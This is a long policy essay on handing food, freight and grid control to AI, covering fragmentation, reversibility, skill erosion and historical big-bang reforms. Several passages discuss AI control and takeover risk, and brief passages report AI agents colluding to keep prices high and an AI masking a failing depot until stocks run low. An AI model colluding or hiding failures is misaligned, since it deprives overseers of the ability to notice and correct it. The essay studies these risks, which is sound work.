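Fragmentation means dividing control among separate systems that can fail, be corrected or be replaced independently. Its supporters see it as a defence against AI with bad goals and obedient AI with a bad owner, as well as against outages. Either kind of AI is dangerous only in proportion to what it controls. If it directs the whole economy, nobody outside it has the means to resist. If it directs only freight in one region, it can do serious harm there, but other regions can send help, stop trading with that region and learn from the mistake.

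Separate systems can contain a fault in much the same way that a body survives the death of individual cells, and constitutions that divide power rest on a similar idea. Supporters of dispersal admit that backups are expensive and that separate authorities are slow to agree. They argue that a country has to choose dispersal deliberately, because the pressure to be efficient will otherwise gradually lead to concentration.

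Somebody must also keep the systems separate, for example by stopping one region's freight AI if it begins to take over its neighbours' warehouses. A powerful AI could do this, but the country would then depend on that AI's goals being right. Alternatively, many AI systems and institutions could restrain whichever one grows too strong, as people do with would-be dictators. That might work if the others notice in time and have reasons to act. However, AI systems have advantages that dictators lack, including the ability to copy themselves and run indefinitely.

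The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays in favour of spreading AI widely, also warns that people who centralise power often promise to use it well or give it up later. It cites the Soviet state, which was supposed to wither away but instead gave Stalin the means to rule by terror. It concedes that spreading powerful technology also helps people who want to cause havoc, and that this threat gives governments a reason to centralise. In the ten regions, one terrible regional failure could persuade voters to put everything under a national system, even if separation had protected the other nine. The Intelligence Curse proposes reducing the danger first, for instance with more secure software and better defences against pandemics, so that governments have less reason to take control.

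### How separate systems can go wrong together

Separate authorities may race to hand over decisions that none of them would have handed over alone. Imagine ten regions that each require human approval before their AI acts. A region that drops this rule saves £10 million a year, but the extra accidents cost it £15 million. If the other regions keep the rule, it also attracts £20 million of business from them, so it gains £15 million overall. If the others have dropped the rule, there is no business to attract, so dropping it too loses the region £5 million, but keeping it would lose the region £20 million of business. Each region therefore drops the rule whatever the others do, and each ends up £5 million worse off than if they had all kept it. A single national government would have no rival regions and could keep the rule, at least until it began to compete with other countries.

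Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem in markets where AI agents trade with one another. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. But they admit that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, which limits how reliable a certificate can be.

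Agents can also do harm together that none of them would do separately. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages, and the vending-machine agents openly agreed to do so. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a larger risk, that a group of limited agents with complementary skills might together match a person's general abilities. For example, one agent might find the data, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assign the work. They call this "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and warn that it could appear gradually, without anyone recognising it. Responsibility would be spread over so many agents and owners that it would be hard to trace who had caused what.

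If that is right, ten small systems that communicate constantly may act as one large system. Testing each system alone would miss what they could do as a group. The dispatch, freight and food systems of one region might each stay within their permissions and still together starve a town, for instance if each treats the town's reduced orders as evidence that it needs less.

Tomašev and colleagues think many agents may be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can inspect one AI's reasoning. They propose that each agent carry an identity tied to a legal owner and that logs record its decisions. Barriers would separate parts of the market, and circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity rose too fast. They have not shown that this design works at the scale of an economy, and they acknowledge that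 human reviewers could not keep up if agents sent them enough requests.

Some of these protections would also bring back the kind of shared component that fragmentation is meant to remove. A central register of agents, for example, could fail for everyone at once. A mechanism that can pause the entire market can also pause it by mistake, as happened on a smaller scale when AWS health checks withdrew healthy machines. Local circuit breakers that isolate one region seem safer than a national switch, but they would act too late against a fault that had already spread.

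Separation can also lose the coordination that a complicated system needs. Spain's grid had many owners, and the panel found that the protection settings on many generators broke the rules or did not fit what the grid needed. Disconnecting at high voltage was a sensible way for each plant to protect expensive equipment, but when many did it within seconds, they brought down the grid they all depended on. Gouverneur reported that investigators also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. A single manager could have imposed consistent settings and would already have had the records. The blackout can be cited in favour of separate grids, because France stayed up and could help, but it also counts against leaving every participant to make its own arrangements.

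Barak sees this as a general problem with AI policy. Some dangers, such as terrorists with powerful models, are reasons for tighter control, while others, such as a few people seizing power, are reasons for wider distribution. A measure against one danger can make another worse, and he doesn't think either extreme is likely to end well. He would keep competition among AI suppliers and limit safety restrictions to specific, measurable risks. He also wants courts, legislatures and the press to have strong AI of their own so they can keep watch on a government that uses it.

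In the ten regions, a compromise along these lines might set national rules for a few matters, such as protection settings, shared fault reports and a minimum level of human approval. The regions would keep their own dispatch, freight and food systems, preferably with different models, and the ability to disconnect. This would deal with the race and much of the coordination problem. It would not make the systems fully independent, and it would give the national rule-maker considerable influence. If only one supplier could meet a national safety standard, all ten regions would have to use that supplier and would, for most practical purposes, be running the same system.

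## What makes a handover hard to undo, and how can it be kept reversible?

A region that disconnects from a national AI system still needs a way to distribute food. Suppose all ten regions have handed food distribution to one AI. The contract lets the government cancel at 30 days' notice, and a switch in the ministry can stop the software at once. After ten years, a fault starts sending much of the country's bread to the wrong towns, and the minister presses the switch. All food deliveries stop, including the correct ones. The planners who used to arrange them have retired, and a court order can't give their replacements the same knowledge.

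If nobody dares to switch the system off, that is a problem even when it works well. If the supplier knows the country can't manage without it, it can raise its price by 40 per cent at the next renewal, and the government will probably pay. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a loss of human influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic means of restoring it. A right to cancel is a realistic means only if somebody can act on it before food runs out.

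### The endurance test

In practice, a handover is irreversible when restoring the old arrangement takes longer than society can endure without the function. For example, if food stocks last five days and rebuilding human dispatch takes six weeks, food would run out 37 days before dispatch was restored.

That calculation assumes nothing moves until the rebuilding is complete, which is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that deliveries recover steadily, from nothing on the first day to normal after 42 days. They would average half of normal, so the country would need 21 days' worth of food from stocks, which hold only five days' worth. The government could ration food to 60 per cent of normal consumption. It could also have kept a small staff able to move 40 per cent of normal deliveries from the first day, while others rebuild the rest. The table shows how many days' worth of food would have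 to come from stocks.

| | Normal consumption | Rationed to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No staff kept | 21 | 7.6 |
| Staff who can move 40% at once | 12.6 | 1.4 |

Neither measure is enough alone, but together they leave more than three days' food in reserve. Rebuilding takes six weeks in all four cases. The country survives because a fallback (a working alternative) can take over immediately, even though it does a mediocre job.

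The time available to recover starts running out when the system fails, which may be well before anybody notices. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. For example, an AI running food distribution might cover for a failing depot by drawing on neighbouring depots' reserves. The shops would stay full while the country's five days of stock shrank to two.

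Both numbers can also get worse when the system works well, because shops run down their stocks and planners leave. A country could pass the test in the first year and fail it in the fifth without anyone deciding to give up control, so the government would have to keep repeating the test. It would also have to test the functions together, since planners can't restart food deliveries in three days if the fuel pumps depend on a grid that takes a week to restore. Spain and Portugal restored their grids within a day of the 2025 blackout partly because somebody had paid to keep some power stations capable of a black start, which means starting without power from the grid.

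### How skills fade

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots one way and then the other. But these skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. The operator will also have to take over when the plant is running abnormally, which takes more skill than usual.

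An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has no time to do so. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

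Her paper argues mostly from earlier research and gives no rate at which skills fade. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a more direct example, a company of almost 1,000 people in Finland. For more than a decade, the company had used specialised software to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over time. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in spreadsheets, and found that they had lost some of their expertise. Those interviewed thought they were quite likely to make mistakes.

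This is a single case, based on 18 interviews, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. It is still closer to a handover than most of the evidence, because the software had done nearly the whole job for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss. If so, a government can't ask its planners whether they could still cope without the AI and rely on the answer. The firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency, according to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024).

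### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence about AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during an examination of the bowel. The clinics used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

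Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without the tool, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the tool may become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

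The researchers did not assign clinics at random to adopt AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been different, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths, and that it's unclear how some patients were chosen for the comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

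Another of the study's figures gives some reason for doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. If the tool helps at all, one would expect a higher figure than before, unless the patients or the working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

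A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their final performance was about the same as at the start.

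Pedersen and colleagues think the results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may wear off after doctors stop using the tool. The trial could also have missed a modest loss, since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who never relied on a tool are unlikely to be harmed by losing it.

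Every doctor in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed things out. That is an important difference from a national handover. A planner who has not planned a delivery for ten years is more like the Finnish accountants, and one hired after the handover may never have learned how. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67 per cent for the rest, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which would be a large part of a fallback crew's job.

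### Staff, drills and their cost

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Bainbridge's suggestions from 1983 are still sensible. She proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, giving them a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basics, but fast and accurate reactions need an expensive, realistic one. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

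The ten regions could practise on the real system by taking turns to run their food deliveries without the AI for a week, so that each did this about five times a year. If manual planning costs 10 per cent more, and one region in ten is always doing it, the drills would add about 1 per cent to the country's delivery costs, plus the planners' salaries. Stocks last only five days, so planners couldn't get through the week by emptying the warehouses. The drills would also allow regular comparisons between the AI and human planners.

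A drill in one region, though, leaves the other nine working, so it won't show what happens if all ten stop. A national drill would, but it could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. Retained staff are also an easy target for cuts, because they seem to do nothing useful in a year without failures. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

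### Ireland's return to paper

The Irish health service once had to fall back on manual work without notice. On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public healthcare, with ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that their owner can't read them. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to stop the program spreading. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments.

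The consultancy PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE's board and published its findings that December. The attackers had entered the HSE's systems eight weeks before the attack, after somebody opened a spreadsheet attached to an email. Security software detected signs of them before 14 May, but nobody fully investigated. On 20 May the attackers released the key that unlocks the files, and the Irish government said it had paid no ransom. Even with the key, the HSE took until 21 September, just over four months, to decrypt all its servers and restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC judged that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

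No country can do without hospitals for four months, so the HSE would have failed the endurance test if it could only have recovered by repairing its software. It coped because doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients and could provide a reduced service using paper from the first day. Staff had used the computers to store and move information but had kept making the decisions themselves. If an AI had been choosing treatments for ten years, paper would have helped much less.

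### Spare capacity, suppliers and prices

Human planners who remember how to do the work still need enough vehicles and buildings to do it. An efficient AI might run a region with only 80 of its 100 lorries and three of its five warehouses. Selling the rest takes a few weeks, but replacing a warehouse can take years. The manual system may have needed all five warehouses, because people need more spare capacity when they plan.

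A government could keep the old arrangement running in parallel until it trusts the new one. If the old system costs £100 million a year and the AI costs £60 million, running both for two years costs £120 million more than keeping the old one alone, which would take three years of savings to recover. A cheaper version keeps only the planners, who draw up a plan each day that nobody carries out. This would reveal many of the AI's mistakes but give the planners weaker practice. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge by using it and seeing whether it was right, and these planners would never see whether their plans worked.

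Other businesses may also disappear. Before the handover, a planner who ran short of flour could ring several wholesalers and compare their prices. If the AI allocates all the flour, the wholesalers have no role and close. Ten years later, the planner has nobody to ring, and no one knows what flour would cost in a market. Restoring the market means finding new traders, giving them credit and waiting for them to work out prices, which could take much longer than retraining the planners.

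To prevent this, the government could keep a fifth of the food trade outside the system, with private wholesalers and open prices. If central coordination cuts costs by 15 per cent wherever it applies, keeping a fifth outside would give up savings worth 3 per cent of total costs. In an emergency the private wholesalers could expand, but they could hardly grow fivefold in a week to replace the system. Their prices would be a rough guide at best, since an AI that bought four-fifths of the flour would influence what everyone else paid.

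### Data and exit plans

After ten years, the supplier's computers would hold the records of what each shop sells, which roads flood and which depots are slow at night. If only the supplier's software can read these records, a new operator would have to start again. A public body could prevent this by receiving a complete copy every day, in a documented format, and regularly checking that a different system can use it. The checks would be expensive, although storage is cheap. A second copy also gives thieves another target, and a supplier whose customers can leave easily may charge them more.

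Records of an AI system's decisions can't fully replace the system. They show that it sent two lorries to a village, for example, but perhaps not why. The supplier normally owns the trained model that made the choice, and a rival supplier can't necessarily reproduce that model from the orders it gave.

Financial firms in the European Union already have to plan for leaving a supplier. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have exit strategies when they rely on outside technology companies for critical or important functions. The strategies must cover cases such as the supplier failing or its service getting worse. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting their business. They must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Their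 contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

Testing is the most useful of these requirements for a national system, but firms could dispute what "sufficiently" means, and a tabletop discussion is much cheaper than actually moving a service. The law also deals with firms that leave one supplier while others carry on. If all ten regions named the same company as their alternative, it couldn't take them all at once. With a single national system, there might be no other company to name, and the only exit would be to return to the planners.

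### Decisions too fast for people

Suppose the freight AI sends out 50,000 instructions a day and a human planner can manage 200. Replacing it would take 250 planners. If the country has kept 60, they can issue 12,000 instructions a day, about a quarter of what the system needs. Even with perfect skills and data, they couldn't close that gap, because the freight network has come to depend on more decisions than they can make.

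The fallback therefore needs a simpler way of working, such as a standing timetable in which the same lorries visit the same shops on fixed days and people deal only with exceptions. This would waste fuel and some food, and it would work only if the country kept enough lorries and shelf space to cope with less well-timed deliveries. Keeping that spare capacity is a continuing cost, since an AI allowed to remove it would do so.

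People watching a fast system can't check it properly. Bainbridge observed that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can judge only whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. To let operators follow the details, designers would have to make the computer work more slowly and use methods people understand, even where these are less efficient.

Some jobs have no human fallback. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a plant should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Part of the fallback for an AI on the electricity grid would have to be another machine, preferably a simple one that has as little as possible in common with the AI.

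### Who would want to go back?

A handover benefits some groups, which then have a reason to oppose undoing it. The supplier collects fees, the treasury has spent the savings, and city shoppers pay less for food. The planners who retired and the wholesalers who closed might have argued for a return, but they have lost their influence. A region that gets worse service may want the old system back, but it has only one vote in ten.

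People with nothing at stake may also resist reversing a handover. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models organisations that give each task to whichever option is most useful. Usefulness depends on quality, cost, and how well staff, software and procedures fit the option, and this fit improves with use. Suppose human planners score 10 and the AI scores 11, and every year of use adds half a point for fit. After ten years the AI has 16 points. Its own performance could then fall from 11 to just over 5 and, with the 5 points for fit, it would still beat the planners. Each year's decision to keep it would be reasonable, at least to anyone considering only that year.

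One remedy is to have the AI's power to act alone expire after a fixed term, such as two years, unless the legislature votes to renew it. Those who want to keep the arrangement then have to persuade the legislature each time. Britain has long done something similar with its armed forces, whose governing legislation expires unless Parliament renews it. Parliament routinely does, which suggests that an expiry date alone may not make anyone reconsider. Short terms also have a drawback, because a supplier that might lose the work in two years will invest less or charge more.

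A lapse is also not a credible threat without a fallback, because legislators who must choose between renewing the AI's authority and letting people go hungry will renew it. The law could tie renewal to the drills, so that the AI keeps its authority only in regions that have recently managed a full week without it. Where a region fails, the government would have to hire and train people before the next vote, while the AI continued under a short extension. Ministers could abuse these extensions, so the law would need to limit their number.

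### Controlling irreversibility instead of proving safety

Shu and Wei argue that AI safety should centre on irreversibility. They think nobody can prove that an advanced AI will always act correctly in an open-ended world, so society should ensure that no single system can cause irreversible harm by itself. Even a very small risk per order adds up over many orders. If each dispatch order had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm, and the chances were independent, an AI sending 2,880 orders a day would have about a 65 per cent chance of causing it within a year.

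One proposal sets three boundaries. An AI should have no authority to make decisions that are very hard to reverse. It should have no direct control of critical resources, such as energy or large pools of capital. It should not increase its own permissions or capacity faster than an outside body allows. The proposal includes a theorem that, within these boundaries, a human institution remains the main centre of control.

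Shu and Wei's theorem proves less than it seems to. They measure control by multiplying how many decisions a body makes, how much each matters, how widely each applies, and what share take effect without real outside review. By that measure, an AI making a million trivial decisions a day could score higher than a cabinet making two important ones, even if the AI respected all three boundaries. The proof avoids this problem by considering only the areas that the boundaries protect, which makes its conclusion close to its assumption that an AI will not control what it has no authority over. Shu and Wei present no data, which they call their most important limitation.

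In some cases, the boundaries would also be a poor guide to whether a handover can be reversed. Each order to a food lorry is easy to reverse, so the first boundary might let an AI run all the country's deliveries while the planners retired and the wholesalers closed. Human managers would have made those cuts, each for a sensible reason. Shu and Wei describe this kind of gradual erosion, but a rule about individual decisions doesn't prevent it. The second boundary would forbid an AI to control a power grid directly even if engineers practised running it by hand every week.

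Their warning about human oversight is more useful. They argue that a person who approves a machine's proposals under time pressure, with little information and no good alternative, is not really in control, and that people must be able in practice to interrupt and reverse what the system does. The endurance test could make that requirement measurable. Under the test, a region could use AI dispatch if its engineers had recently kept the power on without it. An AI food system that seemed harmless would have to stop expanding once planners needed six weeks to replace it and the warehouses held five days of food.

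## What happened when countries and organisations changed everything at once?

Countries and companies have made sudden, sweeping changes before, though none has handed an economy to an AI. Their experience helps test the old advice to change things in small, reversible steps.

### The case for small steps

In a 1940 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper advised reformers to look for the worst evils in a society and change one institution at a time. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints the lecture for programmers who want to tear down working software and build something perfect. Popper contrasted this piecemeal approach with Utopian engineering, which starts from a blueprint for a whole society. He argued that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society, because people can learn how only by making mistakes and correcting them. Someone who changes pensions, farming and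 the courts all at once can't tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a society also inconveniences so many people for so long that the planners have to ignore complaints, and so they miss the justified ones, as China's leaders did before the famine.

Popper agreed with defenders of big changes that a trial in one isolated village is a poor test for a whole country. But he said that a new tax or a new kind of insurance is a small experiment under real conditions. He also accepted that engineers can design an entire factory in advance, because many small improvements to older factories have taught them how. By that reasoning, a country could eventually hand all its electricity dispatch to an AI, but only after a lot of experience with smaller handovers.

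The political scientist James Scott reached similar conclusions in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of failed government schemes such as Soviet collective farms. Working Library's *Take small steps* quotes his four rules. Planners should take a small step and observe the result before taking another, prefer changes they can easily undo, leave room for surprises, and assume that people who join later will improve the design. A passage quoted by Schansblog (2018) shows that Scott did not oppose all planning. He blamed the worst disasters on overconfident planners who had an authoritarian state behind them and faced a society too weak to resist.

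This advice rests on assumptions that may not hold. Popper assumes that institutions are separate enough to change one at a time, that leaders listen, and that mistakes are small enough to survive. Scott assumes that planners will see the consequences of a step soon after taking it, even if they can't predict them. If an AI takes over food distribution and the human planners lose their skills over ten years, watching for six months before the next step will not reveal the problem.

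Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, objects that some problems are so entangled that solving one alone makes another worse. He compares policies to a landscape in which height represents how well a society does. A society that only takes small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. In the ten regions, for example, electric lorries are useless without charging points, and nobody will build charging points without electric lorries. Alexander would change such connected things together and leave the rest alone. He still agrees with Popper that planning a whole society doesn't work, and his main evidence is that the Soviet Union tried so hard and failed.

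It can also be hard to tell whether a change under way is piecemeal or wholesale. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper himself at first regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

### Russia, Poland and China

The largest test came when communist countries introduced markets. Roland (2003), in *Transition*, describes two schools of thought among economists. One, often called the Washington consensus, wanted governments to free prices, control inflation and privatise firms as fast as possible. Its supporters thought the benefits were certain and the political opportunity brief, so they wanted to make the changes hard to reverse. The other school, which Roland prefers, thought even sensible reforms might turn out badly for the whole economy. It wanted to build on existing institutions, experiment, and be able to reverse whatever failed.

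Russia, Poland and China each made some reforms quickly and others slowly, although people often cite Russia and Poland as fast reformers and China as a slow one.

| | Prices | Ownership | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Most freed in January 1990 | Large state firms privatised slowly, while new private firms grew | Hoped to join the European Union |
| Russia | Most freed in January 1992 | Mass privatisation from 1992 | The Soviet Union had just broken up |
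| China | Planned and market prices side by side in the 1980s | Farming returned to households by 1983, state firms reformed later | Mostly rural, with its government intact |

Cornia and Popov report in *Transition and Institutions* that output fell by 20 to 30 per cent over three or four years in Eastern and Central Europe. Poland did best in the region, and its economy grew rapidly from 1993. In most of the former Soviet Union, output fell for seven years in a row, to less than half its earlier level. China avoided a slump.

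Russian privatisation looked like a success at first. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, called it the country's most successful reform, because by September 1993 privatised firms already employed more than 20 per cent of industrial workers. That figure measured how fast the government had transferred ownership, not how well the new owners ran the firms. Roland reports that many owners stripped their firms of assets. The biggest winners, the oligarchs, became powerful enough to block later reforms of taxation and law enforcement. The government had succeeded in making privatisation hard to reverse, which became a problem when the results were bad.

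Poland freed its prices as abruptly as Russia did and recovered, so Russia's experience does not prove that speed ruined it. Roland thinks one reason for Poland's recovery is that Poles expected to join the European Union, which made the hardship seem worthwhile and the new laws credible. Russians had no such prospect, and many saw the change as the loss of an empire. He therefore considers comparisons between Russia and Central Europe seriously flawed if they ignore this difference. He thinks China is a better comparison, since both countries are large and had to manage mostly without outside help, but China was much poorer and had kept its one-party state.

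China's experience shows that a gradual programme can include rapid steps. Household farming spread from about 1 per cent of rural production teams in 1979 to 98 per cent in 1983. But it began as local experiments, it was limited to one sector, and farmers already had the skills they needed. Its success helped build support for harder reforms of state industry.

### When half a reform helps, and when it hurts

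*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) uses a model to explain why a government might want to pause partway through a set of reforms that work best together but might fail. A government that introduces them one at a time can learn from the first and, if the results are bad, turn back before it has much to undo.

Some invented figures show when starting with one part of a reform is worth the delay. Suppose a reform has an even chance of working, and its two parts are useful only together. Success is worth 100. After a failure, undoing both parts costs 80, but undoing only one costs 20. Starting with one part delays the benefits, at a cost of 10.

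- If the government does both at once, its average result is 10 (half of 100, minus half of 80).
- If the first part reveals whether the whole reform will work, going step by step gives an average of 30 (half of 100, minus half of 20, minus 10).
- If the first part reveals nothing, the government pays 10 to delay the same gamble, and the average falls to zero.

With a 90 per cent chance of success, doing everything at once would be slightly better, by 82 to 78, even if the first step fully revealed the result. So the case for going slowly depends on substantial doubt about the result, an informative first step, and a much lower cost of turning back early than late.

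In the model, voters who would reject the whole package may still accept a first step because they can undo it. If it goes well, they may then support the second step to avoid losing what they have gained. An earlier version of Dewatripont and Roland's paper adds that a gradual reform may become harder to reverse later, because businesses invest once they see it working. Their model therefore supports gradual reform partly because people can reverse it early on and partly because they become less likely to do so over time. This declining chance of reversal is reassuring if the reform is good, but less so if its faults appear late.

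Partial reform can also do worse than either the old system or the new one. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models an economy like Russia's after 1988, where producers could sell to private firms at any price but to state firms only at a fixed price.

Suppose a half-reformed economy lets state firms pay only 10 for a load of timber but lets private firms offer more. A state factory could turn the load into railway wagon parts worth 20 after its other costs. A private builder could make only 14 from it but offers 11, so the sawmill sells to the builder and the economy loses 6. Under full planning, officials would have sent the timber to the factory, and in a free market the factory would have outbid the builder.

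China also allowed two prices, but its officials did more to enforce planned deliveries. A sawmill had to send its quota to the wagon factory at the state price before it could sell extra timber on the market. Roland says reformers designed this system to protect what people already received under the plan while allowing others to gain. The two theories are compatible because Dewatripont and Roland explain what a country can learn from a first step, while Murphy and colleagues explain how badly chosen rules at the boundary between plan and market can make that step fail even when the complete reform would work.

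### What later studies found

Economists have since compared many more countries but haven't settled whether faster reform is better. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, found that most countries that moved ahead early have stayed ahead. It argues that politicians often promoted gradual reform to profit from a half-controlled economy. This is a serious objection to the claim that haste produced the oligarchs, since slow reform also gave insiders time to enrich themselves.

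But the countries that reformed early may have had other advantages, such as better institutions or the prospect of joining the European Union. Ickes (2007), in *Introduction to Transition*, also points out that Belarus and Uzbekistan appeared to be among the best performers in the former Soviet Union, although they had reformed least.

Babecký and Campos (2011), in *Does Reform Work?*, collected estimates from dozens of studies of how reform affected growth in these countries. About a third of the estimates were positive and statistically significant, a third were negative and significant, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. Studies that controlled for institutions and starting conditions were less likely to find a significant benefit. The studies overall mostly measured how much countries had reformed rather than how fast, but such mixed results make confident claims about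 speed hard to defend.

*Gradualism versus Big Bang* uses earlier estimates to simulate growth under gradual and all-at-once reform when governments may have to reverse their reforms. It finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal favours gradual reform. This fits Dewatripont and Roland's theory, but the result comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed the same country trying both approaches.

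### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

In 2019 Gotabaya Rajapaksa ran for president of Sri Lanka promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In May 2021 his government banned imports of chemical fertiliser nationwide, with immediate effect. It lifted the ban for most crops that November. According to official figures, the main rice harvest, gathered early in the year, fell by more than a third, from about 3.1 million tonnes before the ban to 1.9 million in 2022. In September 2022 the United Nations' food agencies estimated that 6.3 million people, more than a quarter of the population, lacked reliable access to enough food.

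The speed of the ban caused further harm. In a 2021 survey by Verité Research, a Sri Lankan think tank, nearly two-thirds of farmers supported the move to organic farming, but most of these supporters said they would need more than a year to make it. Because the ban covered every district, no region was still farming normally and able to make up the shortfall. The reversal also came too late in the season. By the end of November farmers had planted much of the main rice crop, so cheap fertiliser would have helped them less than in September, even if they could have found any.

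The plan was also badly designed, whatever its speed. Urea, a common chemical fertiliser, is 46 per cent nitrogen, while compost is often only 1 or 2 per cent. A hectare of rice that needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen can get it from about 217 kilograms of urea or from 5 to 10 tonnes of compost. Sri Lanka had far too little compost and no good way to move it. The government tried to import organic fertiliser from China, but officials rejected a shipment of 20,000 tonnes after tests found harmful bacteria. Spreading the same plan over ten years would not have supplied the missing nitrogen, but it would probably have exposed the shortage in the first few districts while the rest of the country could still feed them.

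Outside shocks made things worse. The pandemic had stopped most tourism, and Sri Lanka was running out of foreign currency. World fertiliser prices rose steeply in 2021 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so many farmers couldn't afford fertiliser once it was legal. The government stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022. These problems probably explain more of the poor harvest later in 2022 than of the one at the start of the year, which farmers had planted during the ban or just after it ended. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, three World Bank researchers, studied the ban in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (2023) and found large falls in fertiliser imports, farm output and exports of crops that depend on fertiliser. This suggests that the ban caused much of the damage. But the ban alone does not explain Sri Lanka's economic collapse, which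 had older causes, including big tax cuts in 2019.

### TSB's new computer system

After the British bank TSB separated from its former owner, Lloyds, it kept renting Lloyds' computer system. TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had its own technology company, SABIS, build a replacement. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved the accounts of 5.2 million customers to it. The data arrived correctly, but the system failed as soon as customers began to use it. Many could not reach their accounts online, by phone or in branches. Normal service did not fully return until December.

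British financial regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority counted 225,492 complaints in the year after the move, about one for every 23 customers, and put compensation at £32.7 million. TSB reported costs of £330 million from the failure in 2018.

The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB's board and reported in 2019. TSB had first planned to move its customers in November 2017. When it postponed the move by about four months, the board did not ask why that would be enough when some of the work was as much as seven months behind. The review also criticised the decision to move nearly all customers at once. That decision did not cause the technical faults, but it meant they affected millions of people instead of a few thousand.

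The faults came from poor preparation. The system ran in two data centres, but testers checked only one under heavy use and assumed the other would behave the same way. IBM, which TSB called in to help, told the bank it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for deciding whether the system was ready. TSB also relied too much on SABIS's assurances that it was ready.

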